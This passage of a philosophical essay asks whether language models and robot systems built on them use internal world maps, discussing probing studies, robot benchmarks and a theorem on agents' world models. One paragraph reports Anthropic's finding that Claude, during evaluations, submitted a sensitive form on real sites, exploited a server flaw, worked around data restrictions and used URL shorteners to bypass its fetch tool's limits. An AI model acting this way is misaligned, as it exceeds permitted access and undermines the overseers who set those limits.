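Three studies come close to testing whether a model uses an internal map during written reasoning. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had gpt-oss-20b navigate grids with walls. Before the model reasoned, probes could recover a rough map of the grid and plans several moves long. Afterwards, the activations contained less information about the surroundings and more about the next move. The model may have used the map and no longer needed it, or it may have been relying on its written reasoning instead. The probe results don't distinguish between these explanations, and the whole grid was in the prompt anyway.

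*From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (2026) adds an intervention, in which patching spatial information in a model's middle layers reliably shifted its output towards a different path. But the information was faint, faded in the last layers and differed between kinds of spatial task. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) finds that the same internal features matter about equally for written reasoning and direct answers. A model that uses a map for direct answers would therefore plausibly also use it in written reasoning, although the features studied weren't a map.

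A decisive experiment would edit the layout and leave the text alone. The best subject might be a network trained on wandering rather than on shortest routes, since *Cognitive Maps in Language Models* (2025) found that only the former kind of training produced a map-like representation. Researchers would also have to teach it to write out its planning. In the example with the closed street, suppose that Church Street also leads from the market to the museum, by a longer way, and that the model normally prefers Mill Lane. When the model has just written that Bridge Street is closed, researchers change the link in its activations so that Mill Lane leads to a dead end at the harbour. There are three likely results:

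| What the model does next | What it would indicate |
|---|---|
| It writes that Mill Lane leads to the park, as before | The written steps don't use the edited structure |
| It writes that Mill Lane leads to the harbour, then turns back and tries Church Street | It consults the map one link at a time and uses the text to combine the links |
| It goes straight to Church Street, without writing where Mill Lane leads | It combines several links in its activations before writing |

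The last result would be the hardest to attribute to the text, because the model would have avoided a dead end that it never wrote down. The middle result would still show an internal layout guiding the plan, and it is the one to expect because Qin and colleagues found that models combine links on demand.

The experiment would need some controls. An edit of the same size in a random direction shouldn't make the model choose Church Street. After the intended edit, asking how to get from the harbour to the market should produce "Mill Lane", which would help rule out that the edit had only changed one memorised sentence. The edited model should also do better than the original in tests on a town where Mill Lane does end at the harbour. Success would then depend on the match between the map and the town, as exploited resemblance requires.

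Keeping the edit in place would be difficult. Qin and colleagues could hold altered activations fixed because the relations they studied were in the prompt and their models answered directly. A layout stored in the weights can reappear at every new token, so researchers would have to repeat the edit throughout the reasoning, much as Beckmann and colleagues corrected the taxi's position after every move.

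## What models acting through tools and robots show

In the example of the town with the closed street, the model's plan was only text, so a wrong turn had no consequences. But many systems now carry out what a language model writes. If a delivery robot followed the plan and ended up at the harbour instead of the park, it would send back a picture of boats. The wrong link in the map would then have caused a real delivery to fail, and the model would receive evidence of the failure.

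### The loop of command and result

A language model can't move anything by itself. According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, a system that acts consists of a model and a *harness*, an ordinary program that calls the model repeatedly. Suppose that a robot has to fetch a cup from a kitchen. Each round could have four steps:

1. The harness gives the model the instruction and the latest camera image.
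2. The model writes a command, such as "walk forward two metres".
3. The robot's software carries out the command.
4. The harness adds the new camera image to the model's input and starts the next round.

When a text-only model answers "Warsaw" to a question about Poland, it is unclear whether success means predicting what people write or being right about Poland. Success is much clearer when a model directs a robot to fetch a cup from a kitchen, because the robot succeeds only if it brings the cup, whatever people tend to write about kitchens. On Gładziejewski's account, a component's job is what it now contributes to a larger mechanism, so the model's role in controlling the robot is enough to make its success depend on the kitchen. On the historical account that Williams borrows from Shea, it also matters whether outcomes like this one helped to train the model. The model's commands also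 affect what input it receives next, which weakens the complaint that generative AI is passive.

But the feedback loop makes offline use harder to demonstrate, because the model gets a new image after every command and could reach the cup by correcting its course each time. Someone could cross a city the same way, walking from one red ball to the next without knowing its layout. Success in the kitchen is therefore good evidence that something in the system guides action, but weak evidence that it could do so without the kitchen in view.

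### Robots and websites

In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis let language models control a simulated humanoid robot with 29 joints, two three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. Each model made ten scored attempts at each of ten tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 attempts, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 43, and OpenAI's smaller GPT-6.2 Sol in 41.

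The results varied greatly between tasks. Astra was perfect at adding numbers on an abacus and playing melodies on a toy piano. Every model walked the robot to its goal in every navigation attempt that didn't involve moving a package. But in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, only five dishes reached the rack, and no model got any laundry into the washing machine. The models may have had a map of the room but failed at grasping the objects, just as the taxi network had a good map but made errors in tracking its position.

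Results on real robots are also improving quickly. According to 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, the robotics company XDOF tested models on 16 tasks with a two-armed robot, repeating each task 30 times. GPT-6 Astra succeeded 19.6% of the time, and two months later GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 41.2%. One task is to find a marker pen hidden from view. A robot that reached straight for the right place would be relying on something other than the current image, but a robot could also move things aside until the pen appeared. The success rate doesn't distinguish between these methods.

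The same loop works on computers, where the results are files, web pages or error messages. Artificial Analysis reports in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) that GPT-6.2 Astra leads Terminal-Bench-Science, a benchmark in which models carry out scientific research workflows. A model that analyses data this way has to keep its commands consistent with the files it has already created, because a mistake about them can make a later command fail.

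Tool use can have unwanted effects. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website, exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, and worked around restrictions on data. Some of the websites involved belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal, but it has cut live web access for its internal evaluations, as Southern reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026).

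When a model submits a form, it changes an agency's records whether or not anything in the model represents the agency, so such effects are not evidence of a map. In another of Anthropic's cases, which is more informative about agency, Claude used URL shorteners to get around limits in its web-fetching tool. A shortened address was useful only for reaching the page, so this looks like the sensitivity to instrumental value that Butlin's test requires. But the case doesn't show what internal structure led Claude to try this.

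### Yildirim and Paul's criterion

A system can act well in familiar conditions without a model of what it is acting on. *LLMs and World Models, Part 1* describes a game-playing system that seems to have had no concept of the paddle, the ball or the bricks. It chose its moves based on pixel patterns specific to the original game.

Yildirim and Paul (2023), in *From task structures to world models*, draw a similar distinction for language models. A model has *instrumental knowledge* if it can perform a wide range of tasks. To have *worldly knowledge*, it must also use a world model, which preserves the structure of the things it represents. Yildirim and Paul asked GPT-4 ten times whether it is easier to balance a ball on a box or a box on a ball, and it correctly chose the ball on the box every time. When they changed the words to "sphere" and "cube", it chose the cube on the sphere eight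 times out of ten. A model of how objects balance should give the same answer to both questions. They suggest that GPT-4 may instead have compared how plausible the phrases were. Newer models may well pass this test, but researchers can still change the wording of a question, keep the physical situation the same, and see whether the answer changes.

A 2024 version of the paper, which Williams quotes in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, adds that a world model should "enable accurate planning and high-reward actions back in the real world". This is stricter than Gładziejewski's second condition, which a structure could meet by guiding a decision or a judgement without any such planning.

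The demand doesn't require a detailed model. Yildirim and Paul describe research on mazes in which a good simplified model keeps only the walls that affect the route. Likewise, a rough model may be enough to predict whether a liquid will flow left or right, but predicting its exact path requires a finer one. One of the humanoid's tasks is to pour at least 150 ml of water through a coffee dripper and spill no more than 5%. A robot could do this with a fine model of pouring, or with a rough one if it checked the water often.

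The robot scores measure the performance of a whole system, but the criterion applies to a structure within it. To show that a structure meets the criterion, researchers would have to find that structure and show that the plan succeeded because of it.

### A theorem about capable agents

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that if an agent is competent at enough multi-step goals, its choices contain the information needed to predict its environment. This result limits the roboticist Rodney Brooks's 1991 argument that intelligent behaviour doesn't need internal models because a machine can keep consulting the world itself.

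The theorem has three main assumptions:

- The environment has a finite number of states, and fixed probabilities determine what each action leads to. Every state is reachable from every other, and the agent always knows which state it is in.
- The agent chooses its actions without randomness, on the basis of its goal and what has happened so far.
- Goals can have up to n steps and can offer alternatives ("do this or that"). For each goal, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

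Let P be the true probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain result. An observer who sees only the agent's choices can then calculate an estimate P̂ whose error is limited by

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

The proof works by offering the agent a series of bets. Suppose that a door sticks, so that it opens on 70% of pushes. The observer doesn't know this figure. A robot has to push the door ten times, and beforehand it must press a red or a blue button. If it presses red, it succeeds if the door opens at most r times. If it presses blue, it succeeds if the door opens more than r times. The robot can't make the door open more often, so it can only pick the better bet:

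| r | Chance of success with red | Chance of success with blue | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% | Blue |
| 6 | 35% | 65% | Blue |
| 7 | 62% | 38% | Red |
| 8 | 85% | 15% | Red |

An observer who sees the robot switch from blue to red at r = 7 can work out that the door opens with a probability between about 0.64 and 0.74. With 100 pushes and a switch at 70, the range narrows to about 0.69 to 0.70. Repeating this for every state, action and result gives a predictive model of the whole environment.

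A less competent agent may switch too early or too late, which makes the estimate less precise. If δ is 0.1, the formula limits the error for the door to 0.22 when n is 11 and to 0.07 when n is 101. Long goals can compensate for poor performance. An agent with only a tenth of the best possible chance of success (δ = 0.9) must still have information accurate to within about 0.07 if it can handle goals with about 1,000 steps.

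Richens and colleagues prove that the result doesn't hold for agents that pursue only immediate goals. Even a perfect agent of this kind need not reveal any of the probabilities, because to choose well it only has to know which action is best, not how likely that action is to work.

Real robots violate several of the theorem's assumptions. They see only part of a room, language models usually choose their words with some randomness, and the laundry results show that competence at one task doesn't guarantee competence at another. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to partial observation, randomness and less general agents. Richens and colleagues also tested agents in a small environment with 20 states and five actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, but the researchers could still recover an accurate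 model on average. The theorem may therefore apply approximately to systems that don't fully meet its assumptions, but it gives little reason to expect that a robot that never loads laundry has an accurate model of that task.

Even for an ideal agent, the theorem does not establish that anything works as a map. Richens and colleagues say it proves only that a world model exists in the agent's policy (its rule for choosing actions), not that the agent uses the model to plan. For example, the policy could be an enormous table that lists the right action for every goal and every possible history. An observer could recover the door's probability from the table's entries for red and blue, although no part of the table stands for the door. Grush allowed an emulator to be a lookup table, and this is a more extreme version of one.

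The theorem goes further than a probe in one respect, because it recovers probabilities from the agent's own choices, whereas a probe can find information that has no effect on the output. But a vehicle needs a consumer that uses its relations, and the theorem doesn't identify the vehicle or the consumer, which can be found only by looking inside the agent.

Richens and colleagues are also wary of interventions as evidence. They argue that assuming an agent will respond sensibly when researchers edit its supposed world model comes close to assuming that it has one. The warning is fair, but researchers can test for a sensible response instead of assuming it. The taxi network could have failed to choose a correct turn for its new position, and it usually did fail when the researchers inserted patterns for random intersections.

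### Maps that models build but don't use

A model can fail at a task despite containing the map it needs. Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, using the names of fruits arranged on a grid. As in Wurgaft and colleagues' grid experiment, a model received the words in the order of a random walk. It then saw pairs such as "lime" and "fig", where the second fruit was two places to the right of the first, and had to complete a new pair. Lepori and colleagues used this kind of task when they found that models fail to use such structures.

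Matsutani and colleagues put up to 32 solved examples before the question. Each example used the same grid layout with the fruits in different places, so the model couldn't copy an answer from an earlier example. Accuracy improved in nine models from seven families.

In the three Qwen3 models that the researchers examined most closely, probes identified which fruits were neighbours about equally well with and without examples, which suggests that the examples didn't help the models build a better map. The examples did change the directions in the activations along which the models stored the map, so a probe trained on activations with examples couldn't read the map correctly from activations without them.

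The researchers then removed the information about the grid and compared the damage with that from removing random directions. The difference was larger when the model was given examples, so the map contributed more to the answer. With the examples, the model moved the map to where later layers could use it better. Without them, the map was more like the one forgotten in a drawer in Gładziejewski's example.

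These models predicted fruits and did not control anything. Similar examples also improved performance on web tasks, which suggests that models acting on websites may also have useful representations that they don't use. Better scores alone can't confirm this, since the examples could have helped in other ways. The grid came from the prompt, so even the map that the models learned to use was not decoupled from the input.

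A robot's success may therefore have nothing to do with a map that can be read from its activations, and a robot with a good map may still fail. Arghal and colleagues had earlier used probes to read a rough map from a model as it moved through a grid, but their work leaves the same uncertainty.

### Notes, code and controllers

Critics could accept that something in a robot system works as a map but deny that the map is in the language model. In the humanoid tests, each model practised a task five times. Artificial Analysis then kept only the notes and code the model had written, and started every scored attempt afresh with a copy of those files, so whatever the model had learned from practice was in the files. Critics could therefore argue that the plan is in the notes and software, and that the network only reads and writes them.

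Some robots could contain a structural representation even if their networks didn't. Suppose the model writes a program that stores the coordinates of the table, the cup and the shelf, and uses them to steer the robot's hand. The coordinates mirror the layout of the room, and the steering routine can run while the camera points elsewhere. The coordinates and the routine look like a vehicle and a consumer that meet the conditions on action guidance and offline use. Both are in the program rather than the network, but Gładziejewski's conditions don't require a vehicle to be in any particular part of a system.

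In robot tests by Anthropic, models mostly failed when they had to control the joints directly. But they could complete real navigation and manipulation tasks when they supervised a *pretrained controller*, a separate system trained to turn simple commands into movements. In that case, any internal model of how the robot keeps its balance is probably in the controller, though the language model may still determine where the robot goes.

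But notes from practice can't explain everything, because each scored attempt at the humanoid tasks had a different room, layout and lighting. The system had to work out where the shelf was from new images each time, using the network, the code or both.

In *Modern LLMs as robot control policies*, Toropov (2026) compared different ways of dividing the work on a two-armed robot. When GPT-6 Astra steered the robot from camera images, it succeeded in 90% of attempts at an object-selection test, while a conventional control system succeeded in 30%. When Astra only chose from ready-made movements using text descriptions, it succeeded in 25% of attempts at an easier test. Astra therefore seems to contribute a good deal when it can see what the robot is doing. These are small tests by a company that sells AI services, and they don't show that Astra uses a map, because a model that steers by sight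 can see its object throughout.

To find out where the layout is stored, researchers could hide the cup behind a door, delete the program's coordinates and see whether the robot still reaches for the right place. If it did, the program's record couldn't be guiding it. But the model might still have earlier images of the cup in its context, so researchers would also have to block attention to those images before concluding that the network had kept the layout in its activations.
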